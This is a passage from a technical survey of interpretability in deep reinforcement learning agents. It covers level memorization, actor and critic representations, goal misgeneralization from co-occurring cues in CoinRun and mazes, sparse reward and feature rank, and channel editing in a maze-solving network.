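| Uniformly | 49% | 153 | 100 |
| Favoring large value errors | 35% | 170 | 130 |
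| Favoring levels that are hard to identify | 19% | 113 | 97 |

Favoring hard-to-identify levels removed the most information about the level and produced the smallest gap, but mainly because the agents did badly on their training levels. A small gap or a low classifier accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned the game well.

High accuracy is ambiguous too. With uniform sampling, the classifier was right 11.6% of the time in Leaper, 22.3% in CoinRun, 65.5% in Maze and 92.0% in Miner. Each Maze level has its own layout, which is fully visible in every frame, so the classifier could identify the level from a network that represents where the walls are, even if the network had memorized nothing about the solution. The same applies to a CoinRun network with perfect saw detectors, because the positions of the saws help identify the level. Features can be readable and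 still carry a lot of information about the level, so classifier accuracy can't replace ratings or interventions as a measure of legibility. A classifier fitted to an untrained network would at least provide a baseline, as it did in the Atari probes of Anand and colleagues.

The study also doesn't show that training on more levels reduces this information. Garcin and colleagues varied the number of levels only in Miner, where they measured scores and gaps, and they used the classifier only on agents trained on 200 levels. They argue that a network of fixed capacity should be less able to distinguish levels when there are more of them, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

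A smaller gap doesn't settle the question either. They use a theorem that limits the gap to at most

D√(2I/N),

where N is the number of training levels, D is the width of the range of possible values and I is the information that the policy carries about the level. I can't exceed ln N. If the policy identified every level perfectly, the limit would be 0.23D for 200 levels but only 0.015D for 100,000. An agent could therefore recognize each of 100,000 levels and still generalize well.

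The released CoinRun agents would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a classifier to identify the level from each agent's object-detecting layer and compare its accuracy with the existing ratings. They would need to use the same number of levels for every agent, say 100 of its training levels, because chance accuracy depends on that number.

### What separate policy and value networks retain

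In many agents, including the CoinRun agent of Hilton and colleagues, the policy and the value function share all but the final layer. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what each retains when they have separate networks.

They expected the value network to retain more about the level than the policy does, and they illustrate why with an imaginary assembly line. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. To choose correctly, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective. Predicting the total future reward also requires knowing how many parts remain, which differs from level to level. A policy can still memorize, for example by learning that three parts on the line mean level 1, where the triangle is the part to reject. But it can choose correctly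 without memorizing, whereas the value network needs some information about the remaining parts to predict accurately.

They tested this on all 16 Procgen games, again with 200 training levels, and estimated the information from distances between neighboring activations instead of with a classifier. They also measured how much information about the level the observations contained, so each network's information can be expressed as a share of what was available. This partly answers the objection about Maze. The table gives these shares for PPO and two related algorithms, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and its variant DCPG.

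| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate policy network | Separate value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% |

With PPO, using separate policy and value networks instead of a shared one lowered the policy network's information about the level by 20% and raised the value network's by 35%. With PPG and DCPG, the two networks' level information differed by only five or six percentage points, probably because both algorithms also regularly train the policy network to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute most of the extra level information in PPG's policy network to these additional updates.

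The networks also specialized in other ways. With PPO, the separate policy network revealed more than the shared one about which action the agent had taken between two frames, and the separate value network revealed more about whether two frames were consecutive. The researchers also played distracting videos over the camera images in Brax, a simulator for continuous control, and report that the networks specialized there too.

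These results suggest that the value function and the policy may not be equally easy to interpret, even in the same environment. Hilton and colleagues chose and rated features by their attribution to the value function, which seemed to rely on background objects in the agent trained on 100 levels. That agent still had to jump at the right moment, so attributions to its policy outputs might have highlighted saws and enemies more often. If so, the number of training levels would appear to affect the interpretability of features less in the policy than in the value function.

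This is a prediction, because the 2025 study measured information about the level and did not have anyone interpret features. The policy might also have tied its jumps to scenery. If the prediction holds, it affects comparisons between environments. When one study interprets the value function in CoinRun and another interprets the policy in Maze, their results may differ because they explained different outputs. Any such difference should be smaller with PPG than with PPO, so the choice of algorithm could matter as well.

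### Grouping game states by meaning

Some researchers study how a network arranges whole game states rather than examining single features. They often use t-SNE, which plots each state's activations as a point on a plane and tries to keep similar states close together. Mnih et al. (2015) and Zahavy et al. (2016) used it on Atari agents and found groups of states that seemed to belong together.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object that Atari's fixed scenes make such groups hard to interpret. Two frames from the same situation usually have almost the same pixels, so a network could group them by appearance alone. In Procgen, an agent can stand at the edge of a ledge in front of many different backgrounds, so a network that still groups these frames must be responding to something other than overall pixel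 similarity. Zhang et al. also found t-SNE unstable, because its plots changed with the random seed and the number of states.

They therefore added a clustering module to a PPO agent. A small network maps each state's activations to a point on a plane and is trained to keep states close together if they were close in the original layer. The module also has eight cluster centers, which move toward nearby states during training, and each state belongs to the cluster with the nearest center. The module feeds the state's cluster number back into the policy, which uses it when choosing an action.

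The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, and the module hardly affected the agents' scores. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, one cluster contained frames of the agent preparing to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained frames of it approaching the right edge of the level.

Fifteen people then watched clips grouped by cluster, and each person judged two of three games (Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja). They rated whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, whether the clips matched a written description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent's decisions. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5. The raters saw no comparison clips grouped at random or by an untrained network, so it is hard to know how much their ratings reflect the clusters. Towers and colleagues found that people's sense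 of understanding did not track their accuracy, which is another reason for caution.

A pixel comparison gives some support without relying on raters. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each frame and its cluster's average image, before and after training. The average distance rose from 88 to 142 in Ninja and from 77 to 100 in FruitBot, so frames in the same cluster looked less alike after training. In Jumper, it rose only from 105 to 110, which is weak evidence given how widely the distances varied.

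These results don't show that ordinary agents organize states in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the module's training signal also reaches the layers below it and pulls states in the same cluster closer together. When they plotted the activations of an unaltered PPO agent with t-SNE, they found no clear clusters in CoinRun. They also trained every agent on the full range of levels, so the study can't show whether training on more levels makes clusters easier to read.

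The study includes one small intervention, in the game Jumper. The agent searches a cave for a carrot, and an on-screen radar shows the carrot's direction and distance. Some frames in the clusters labeled as touching the carrot contained no visible carrot. The researchers erased the carrot from a frame in these clusters that did show it, and the frame stayed in the same cluster. This suggests that the cluster depended on the radar, although they report only one edited frame. The radar always points to the carrot in ordinary play, so watching the agent would not have revealed whether it was using the radar or the carrot itself.

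## Cues that always occur together

Hilton and colleagues found that some interpretable features in their CoinRun agent had attributions of the wrong sign. In one frame, the saw feature had negative attribution at one position and positive attribution at the position next to it. Their best guess at the cause is collinearity, meaning that some things in the game nearly always appear together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so the agent never has to learn which of them matters. More levels of this kind don't help, because each one contains the same pair.

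### Many ways to add up to 2%

Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case. Suppose V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Let c and w be 1 when the coin and the wall are in view and 0 otherwise. If the network computes ac + bw, training requires only that a + b = 2.

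| Weights for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

In training, the coin and the wall always appear together, so all three networks behave identically. Integrated gradients would attribute *a* to the coin and *b* to the wall. An attribution of −1 to the wall is therefore correct for the second network, but it doesn't mean that walls are harmful in the game.

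The starting weights can determine which solution the network reaches. Gradient descent on the squared error (2 − a − b)² always changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b stays constant. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), while weights that start at (2.5, −1.5) end at (3, −1). A hundred thousand more levels with both objects would only repeat the equation a + b = 2. Levels that show the coin without the wall would add a second equation, which would fix both weights.

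Real networks, which are more complex, can also behave identically but receive different attributions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi, changing only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and its input was a list of ten numbers. Using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each one is, the researchers found that 82 of the policies behaved identically. But when they ranked the ten inputs by gradient saliency, only 21 of the 82 shared their exact ranking with another policy.

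The published rankings differ only moderately, with fuel always second or third. The policies behaved identically on five jobs, but when five of them had to complete seven jobs, their chances of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings could have predicted which policies would fail.

### The coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents do when such cues no longer occur together. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. They trained agents with PPO on modified Procgen games, usually on 100,000 levels, so a shortage of levels is unlikely to have caused the misgeneralization.

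In their CoinRun experiment, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level during training, but in a random reachable place during testing. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin, so the coin may have had some influence. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

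In a maze experiment, an agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Weakening the link between cheese and corner helped less here. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.

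A second maze experiment separated color from shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less intuitive explanation. They noticed that shrinking the image to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent sees made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents.

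A yellow pixel has high red and green values and no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On black backgrounds, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent that looks for high green values will choose a yellow gem over a red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. Across the agents, the preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in whether they chose the gem or the red line. Much of the apparent preference for color was an arbitrary choice between two channels that always occurred together in training.

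### What inspection could have revealed

Hilton and colleagues interpreted an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun, and its coin feature looked as convincing as its saw feature. Researchers studying goal misgeneralization tested the same agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. The coin could receive positive attribution in ordinary levels, but it generally received none after being moved. The dataset examples also changed, showing several features that mixed coins with saws or colored ground instead of one coin feature. The researchers considered this evidence inconclusive, but it suggests that the network detected coins only in their usual surroundings.

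There was a warning in the training levels, where Langosco and colleagues' gradient maps of V for their own agent highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. But they concluded only that the wall seemed more important, since the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

Comparing images with and without the coin gave a clearer answer. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, V was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. This test can be done without running the agent in a new game, but someone must first suspect the coin and produce images that separate it from the wall.

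Even a perfect explanation of the value function, V, would have wrongly predicted what the policy did. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, V was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function had learned to depend on the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, even though both used the same convolutional layers.

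Deleting the coin feature from the network could have separated the coin from the wall without changing the game. Hilton and colleagues deleted features for saws and left-moving enemies, but not for coins. If an agent without its coin feature had still finished nearly every ordinary level, that would have been strong evidence that it didn't need the coin. The test would be less informative if one feature responded to both the coin and the wall, which is possible because nothing in training pushes the network to represent them separately.

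### Timers, clouds and the opponent's paddle

A cue can also change with an agent's progress without being part of the task. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that earned reward for moving right through 47 training levels of Sonic the Hedgehog. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as clouds and background textures. The background scrolls backward as Sonic runs forward, so it indicates how far he has come.

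The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training score of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. As with the score display in Amidar, a saliency map suggested the shortcut and an intervention confirmed that it mattered.

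Song and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which each observation combines f(s), which shows the state s the same way in every level, with g_θ(s), which shows it in a way that depends on the level θ. In the linear version, an agent trained on one level can take a share α of its action from the stable part and 1 − α from the level-specific part, for any α. This is the same ambiguity as with the coin and the wall. But here training on more levels can help, because g_θ changes between levels and only α = 1 works in all of them.

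The end wall in CoinRun appears with the coin in every level, so in this model it would belong to the stable part. The number of levels therefore matters only for cues that change between levels, such as the scenery that identifies a particular level.

Atari games have no new levels, so nothing in training breaks the links between cues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduces HackAtari, which changes the console's memory to create more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most variations make a game simpler, so people should do at least as well as before, and greater difficulty can't explain a drop in an agent's score in these versions. Agents trained with several algorithms and architectures did much worse on many, but not all, of the simplified games.

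In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height indicates where the ball is. Agents learned to rely on the paddle and played badly when it stopped following the ball. Importance maps did not reveal this shortcut, because a highlighted paddle looks reasonable.

### Counting levels that separate the cues

Most of these training sets lacked what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls distinguishing levels, where an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall short on the right one. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same path. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes the level distinguishing.

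Let α now be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average could produce an agent that ignores the right goal completely. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, an average score within 0.02 of the optimum doesn't rule out such an agent.

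The experiments varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, while the standard training method generated new levels for every update, so the supply of levels was effectively unlimited. With cheese in a corner, and with keys and chests, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. When the wrong goal was a dish that normally held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent this. So even the threshold for the share of distinguishing levels depends on the pair of cues.

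The way training selects levels can also change which cue an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so it practices more on those levels. The most capable method calculated the best possible reward exactly. It prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of levels that separated the cues, down to the lowest they tested, one in 100,000. Two agents trained with the same level generator may therefore rely on different cues if their training selects levels differently.

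Researchers should therefore ask how often two cues vary independently in the levels the agent actually practices on to predict whether an attribution will separate them reliably. Counting levels doesn't measure this. In CoinRun, saws appear in many surroundings, and deleting the saw feature specifically affected deaths by saw. Coins always appear at the end, and the coin feature failed when they were moved. These cases fit the prediction, but a proper test would train several agents at each value of α and check whether their attributions agree more as α rises.

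Such a measure requires a list of cues that might be confused, and this list may be hard to write in advance. For the yellow line, most people would list color and shape but not the red and green channels.

### Shortcuts that are easy to read

A network that relies on the wrong cue can still be interpretable. If an agent finds its goal by looking for high green values, a person can describe that rule in a few words and test the prediction that the agent will follow a green line. In the toy case, the network with weights 0 and 2 ignores the coin, yet it is easier to understand than the one with weights 3 and −1, which uses both cues.

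The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels had a different problem. Their features responded to scenery that was useful only in particular levels. Training on more levels can remove the advantage of memorizing that scenery, but the agent can still learn a simple shortcut that is easy to interpret. A high interpretability rating is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal.

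But some shortcuts may not be simple. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the color-channel rule from the agents' choices, without examining the networks. The rule did not fit every agent. One preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. Reliance on a single color channel can't explain this, because the gem is bright in both the red and green channels. The researchers suggest this agent may have learned to detect shape as well as color.

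## Sparse rewards and the quality of learned features

Training favors a feature only if it helps the network predict reward or choose actions that earn it. Reward is sparse if the agent often has to act for hundreds of steps before receiving any. Sparse reward could plausibly make features harder to interpret, but the clearest cases of poor features come from agents that almost never reached the reward.

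### From reward to features

A value network's last step is to multiply the activations of its final hidden layer, φ(s), by a list of weights w, so that V(s) = φ(s) · w. DQN and its relatives train by temporal-difference learning, in which the target for V(s) is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, write the resulting change in a state's features as

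Δφ(s) = α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))w,

where α is the learning rate and the expression in parentheses is the prediction error. Reward therefore affects the features only through this error. If two states have the same target, the error gives the network no reason to represent them differently.

Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps. In one version of the task, the agent receives a reward of 1 every 50 steps, and in the other it receives a reward of 1 only at the end. The table gives the correct values for an agent that always succeeds.

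| Steps left | Every 50 steps, γ = 0.99 | Only at the end, γ = 0.99 | Every 50 steps, γ = 0.999 | Only at the end, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.46 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 0.74 |
| 260 | 2.18 | 0.07 | 5.26 | 0.77 |
| 240 | 1.56 | 0.09 | 4.36 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When rewards are frequent, the agent collects one between 260 and 240 steps from the end, and the value drops by 0.62 or 0.90, depending on the discount. To predict this drop, the network has to detect whether the reward is still there. When the only reward comes at the end, the value changes by less than 0.02 over the same steps.

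The discount matters more when the agent might fail. If a saw 300 steps from the end kills the agent one time in five and the only reward comes at the end, the saw lowers the value from 0.74 to 0.59 at a discount of 0.999, but only from 0.05 to 0.04 at 0.99. Detecting the saw therefore improves the predictions much more at 0.999, the discount that Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun. But if the agent never reaches the reward, the correct values and advantages are zero everywhere at either discount, so training the policy can't supply the missing signal either.

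Lyle and Rowland showed that, without reward, the features of an idealized agent with a very large number of value outputs, whose weights stay fixed, follow dφ/dt = −(I − γP)φ, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states. For example, suppose there are two states, the next state is equally likely to be either, and γ = 0.99. A feature starts at 3 in one state and 1 in the other. Its average shrinks at a rate of 1 − γ, or 0.01, while the difference between the states shrinks at a rate of 1. At t = 5, the feature is 1.91 in one state and 1.90 in the other. Although it is still far from zero, it has lost almost all its information about which state the agent is in.

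In larger environments, the features pick up some information about which states lead to which before they vanish. With a single value output, the network can instead predict zero by shrinking w, and the formula for Δφ shows that the features then stop changing.

### Feature rank and capacity loss

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) looked for this collapse in Atari agents. Capacity loss means a network gets worse at fitting new targets after training on a series of earlier ones. This is a problem for an agent because its value targets change whenever its policy improves.

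They also used a quicker measure, feature rank. To compute it, a researcher runs n observations through the network, stacks the final hidden layer's activations as the rows of a matrix, divides by √n and counts the singular values above a small threshold, such as 0.01. Each singular value measures the strength of the activations along one independent direction, so two units that always fire in the same ratio add only one to the rank. A high rank means the network can assign different values to many states by changing only its last layer.

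A related measure, effective rank, is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum. If the singular values are 5 and 1, both measures give 2. If all the activations then shrink a thousandfold, the feature rank falls to 0 while the effective rank remains 2. Lyle and colleagues preferred feature rank because it detects when features shrink to zero.

"Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning" (Lyle et al., 2022) reports higher feature rank in Pong, where points come often, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Feature rank is roughly the number of linearly independent features a network has learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collapsed most in QR-DQN. This fits the theory that features collapse when a network trains many outputs to predict zero, as QR-DQN does without reward.

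Pong and Montezuma's Revenge differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested a version of Pong without the penalty for losing a point. The images and rules stayed the same, but an agent that never scored received no reward signal. In one unlucky run, the features collapsed, and the agent solved the game only after they recovered. This test nearly isolates the effect of reward, although agents that play differently also see different frames. Lyle and Rowland tried similar changes in Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert, but no agent learned to play the altered games.

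The feature rank of Rainbow agents declined in most of the 57 Atari games after the first 10 million frames, so sparse reward can't be the only cause of falling rank.

One remedy is to give the network more to predict. Lyle and Rowland added outputs that predict the values of randomly generated reward functions, called random cumulants. These functions vary even when the game gives no reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this extra task had a higher feature rank and scored better.

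Another remedy, initial feature regularization (InFeR), adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to match their initial values multiplied by 100. In Montezuma's Revenge, a double DQN agent that explored only through occasional random moves earned no reward. With InFeR, it overtook an ordinary Rainbow agent in the last 40 million frames, so poor exploration was not the only obstacle. But InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids.

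### High rank without legible features

Feature rank counts the independent directions in a layer, whether or not anyone can interpret them. InFeR preserves functions of the screen computed with random weights, and nobody would expect those functions to be interpretable. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most runs a network's effective rank was highest before training.

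A low-rank representation can also have features that are easy to describe. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that two features, the agent's x and y coordinates, contain all the necessary information about the state in its maze. A rank of two would be enough to represent them, and adding irrelevant features would raise the rank without making the network easier to interpret. In Pong, Norton found an agent with only three active neurons in its first trained layer, and could tell which neurons distinguish actions and which encode value.

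Rank is unreliable even as a measure of how well an agent can learn. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues trained Atari agents on recorded play. Higher effective rank correlated with better performance when they varied only a few settings, but the relationship disappeared when they varied many.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained DQN agents to label images. One task rewarded every correct label, while a sparse task used the same images but rewarded only correct labels for one of the ten classes. Higher feature rank went with a better or worse ability to fit new targets, depending on the reward structure. The sparse task also changed which image came next, so reward was not the only difference between the tasks.

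Later results are mixed. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a model trained on several Atari games lost effective rank as its performance collapsed. But Bu and colleagues found that some agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, kept earning higher returns even though the rank of their value networks had collapsed and more than three quarters of the units were dormant. HalfCheetah rewards forward speed at every step, so rank can collapse without sparse reward.

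### Rare reward and failure to learn

In Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards, Such and colleagues found that DQN and A2C agents had random-looking filters consistently across runs. These agents often failed to learn the game. In Seaquest, the filters of agents trained with gradients had spatial structure and often gave less weight to older frames. Such and colleagues attribute the difference to the failure to learn, since gradient-trained agents often had structured filters in games where they beat random play. The Venture result therefore doesn't establish that sparse reward itself prevents a network from learning structured features.

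Random-looking filters don't prove that an agent has failed. Evolved agents had irregular filters even when they played competitively, and two of Norton's agents with frozen random filters reached expert level in Pong.

CoinRun gives a reward only for reaching the coin at the end of a level, yet Hilton and colleagues found readable object detectors in their agent. The agent completed nearly every level, so it could learn from experience which situations led to the reward and which led to death. The comparison with Venture isn't controlled, because the algorithms, networks and variety of levels also differed. But it does show that readable features don't require frequent reward, as long as the agent can learn to reach it. Learning to reach the reward isn't sufficient, since the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels also succeeded but had few readable features.

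*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish reward that arrives late from reward that is hard to reach. In its model, an agent chooses a series of movements and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. If the agent initially misses by a distance d, measured in units of the target's effective size, the learning time is roughly proportional to e^(d²/2)/d² when d is large. Increasing d from 3 to 5 therefore makes learning take about a thousand times longer.

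Dividing the episode into more steps causes no such slowdown. The agent first learns to reach the target and then spends a comparatively short time improving its route. The slowdown is also much milder when the situation varies greatly between episodes, which might help explain why agents can learn CoinRun from a final reward. But the model is linear and has no hidden layers, so it provides no direct evidence about features.

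Experiments with deep networks also show that the effect of sparse reward depends on the task. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to orient crystals. Replacing detailed feedback with a constant penalty per step and a final reward slowed training, but the agent eventually performed equally well. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), agents in a simulated lunar lander scored about 143 with sparse reward and 140 with dense reward, but on a robot arm task they scored 0 with sparse reward and 64 with dense. Comparing the features of the two robot arm agents would mostly show how a failed agent differs from a working one.

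### Curiosity in place of reward

Such and colleagues suggested studying whether curiosity changes what an agent represents. A curiosity-driven agent receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so it can learn even when the game gives no reward. Pandey compared two ordinary agents in CoinRun, trained with DQN and PPO, with three curiosity-driven ones. One used the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards an agent when it predicts the features of the next frame badly. Another used random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent when one network fails to predict the output of another network that is random and fixed. The third combined RND and PPO but used a different network design, a transformer.

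Pandey introduces two measures based on saliency maps. Attention diversity is how widely a map spreads over the image, and attention change rate is how much the map shifts over time. The paper reports that curiosity-driven agents had maps that spread more widely and shifted more, but it gives no formula or scores for either measure. Its results table instead lists a coverage figure, which was 37.6% for ICM, 35.2% for the transformer agent, 33.0% for RND, 31.5% for PPO and 28.1% for DQN.

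These figures are weak evidence about legibility. A broad map can highlight more relevant objects or more irrelevant scenery, and Pandey did not test the maps by intervening on the network. PPO and the transformer agent earned the most reward from the game, but neither had the broadest maps. DQN had the lowest coverage but also learned little, so here too the effect of reward type can't be separated from the effect of failing to learn. RND and PPO are a closer match, but their coverage differs by only 1.5 percentage points, and the paper doesn't say how many times each agent was trained.

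Pandey also reports that curiosity-driven agents had better-organized internal representations. But that analysis used a separate autoencoder trained on the frames each agent collected, not the agents' own activations. It can therefore show that a curious agent visited more varied places, but not that its network represented them more clearly.

All five agents trained on ten levels for one million steps. Few features were readable even at 100 levels, so if curiosity makes features more readable, the effect might not appear at this scale.

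### Varying only the reward

A limited literature search found no study that changes only how often reward arrives and then measures how interpretable the learned features are. The closest, *From Sparse to Dense*, trained agents in a 3D maze under different reward schedules, replayed the same route through each network at several stages of training, and measured how quickly the hidden states settled. It did not test whether anyone could interpret those states.

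CoinRun would suit such a study because agents already learn it from the final reward. Researchers could add a reward of γh(s′) − h(s) at every step, where h(s) is higher when the agent is closer to the coin and zero once the episode ends. *From Sparse to Dense* uses this technique, called potential-based shaping, because it makes reward frequent without changing which policy is best.

But shaping also changes the value function. Over an episode, the added rewards sum to −h(s), so the new value is V(s) − h(s). If h(s) were 0.999^t, where t is the number of steps left, the new value would be close to zero everywhere for an agent that almost never fails. More frequent reward would then make the value targets flatter, which alone could change attributions to the value function. The advantages would stay the same, because shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount. A fair comparison would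 therefore use agents with equal success rates and attribute their policy outputs instead of their values.

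## Mazes and Sokoban: environments laid out on a grid

Researchers have explained agents in unusual detail in two games, Procgen's Maze and Sokoban. Everything in both games sits on the squares of a grid, but the games differ in how often they give reward. In Maze, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the cheese. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent loses 0.1 for each step and earns 1 for each box it places on a target.

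### Why a grid might help

A square in Sokoban is always in one of seven states: wall, floor, box, agent, empty target, box on a target, or agent on a target. A researcher can therefore write the full state of an 8 × 8 board as 64 labels. The rules are also local, meaning that what happens to a square depends on the squares around it, so an agent could represent its planned moves one square at a time.

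Convolutional networks suit such boards because, if the layers never shrink the image, each channel keeps one activation per square. A researcher can then draw the channel as a grid and lay it over the real board. This advantage comes from the network rather than the game. A network that mixed all the squares together in its first layer would lose it, even though the puzzle would still have 64 exact labels.

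### Channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

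About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16 × 16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps by eye and found 11 channels whose activations tracked the cheese's location in the maze.

To test this, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. They checked 200 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

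The channels also seem to carry a good deal of information besides the cheese's location. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, and still changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked toward the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path:

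P = (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps would follow the direct path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route from the start to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese to a square drew the agent there more reliably than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

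Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but they may only represent where the cheese is. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent often behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. The agent also ignores real cheese in some places, so it makes sense that it sometimes ignores an edited activation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later analysis of the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as "go up", "go right", "go down" or "go left". When the cheese was outside the top right region, these channels often pointed to the top right anyway. The network can therefore represent the cheese's location in a way researchers can read, even when the agent doesn't go there.

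### A memory shaped like the board

In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether an agent that plays well has learned to plan ahead, even though its designers gave it no model of the game's rules.

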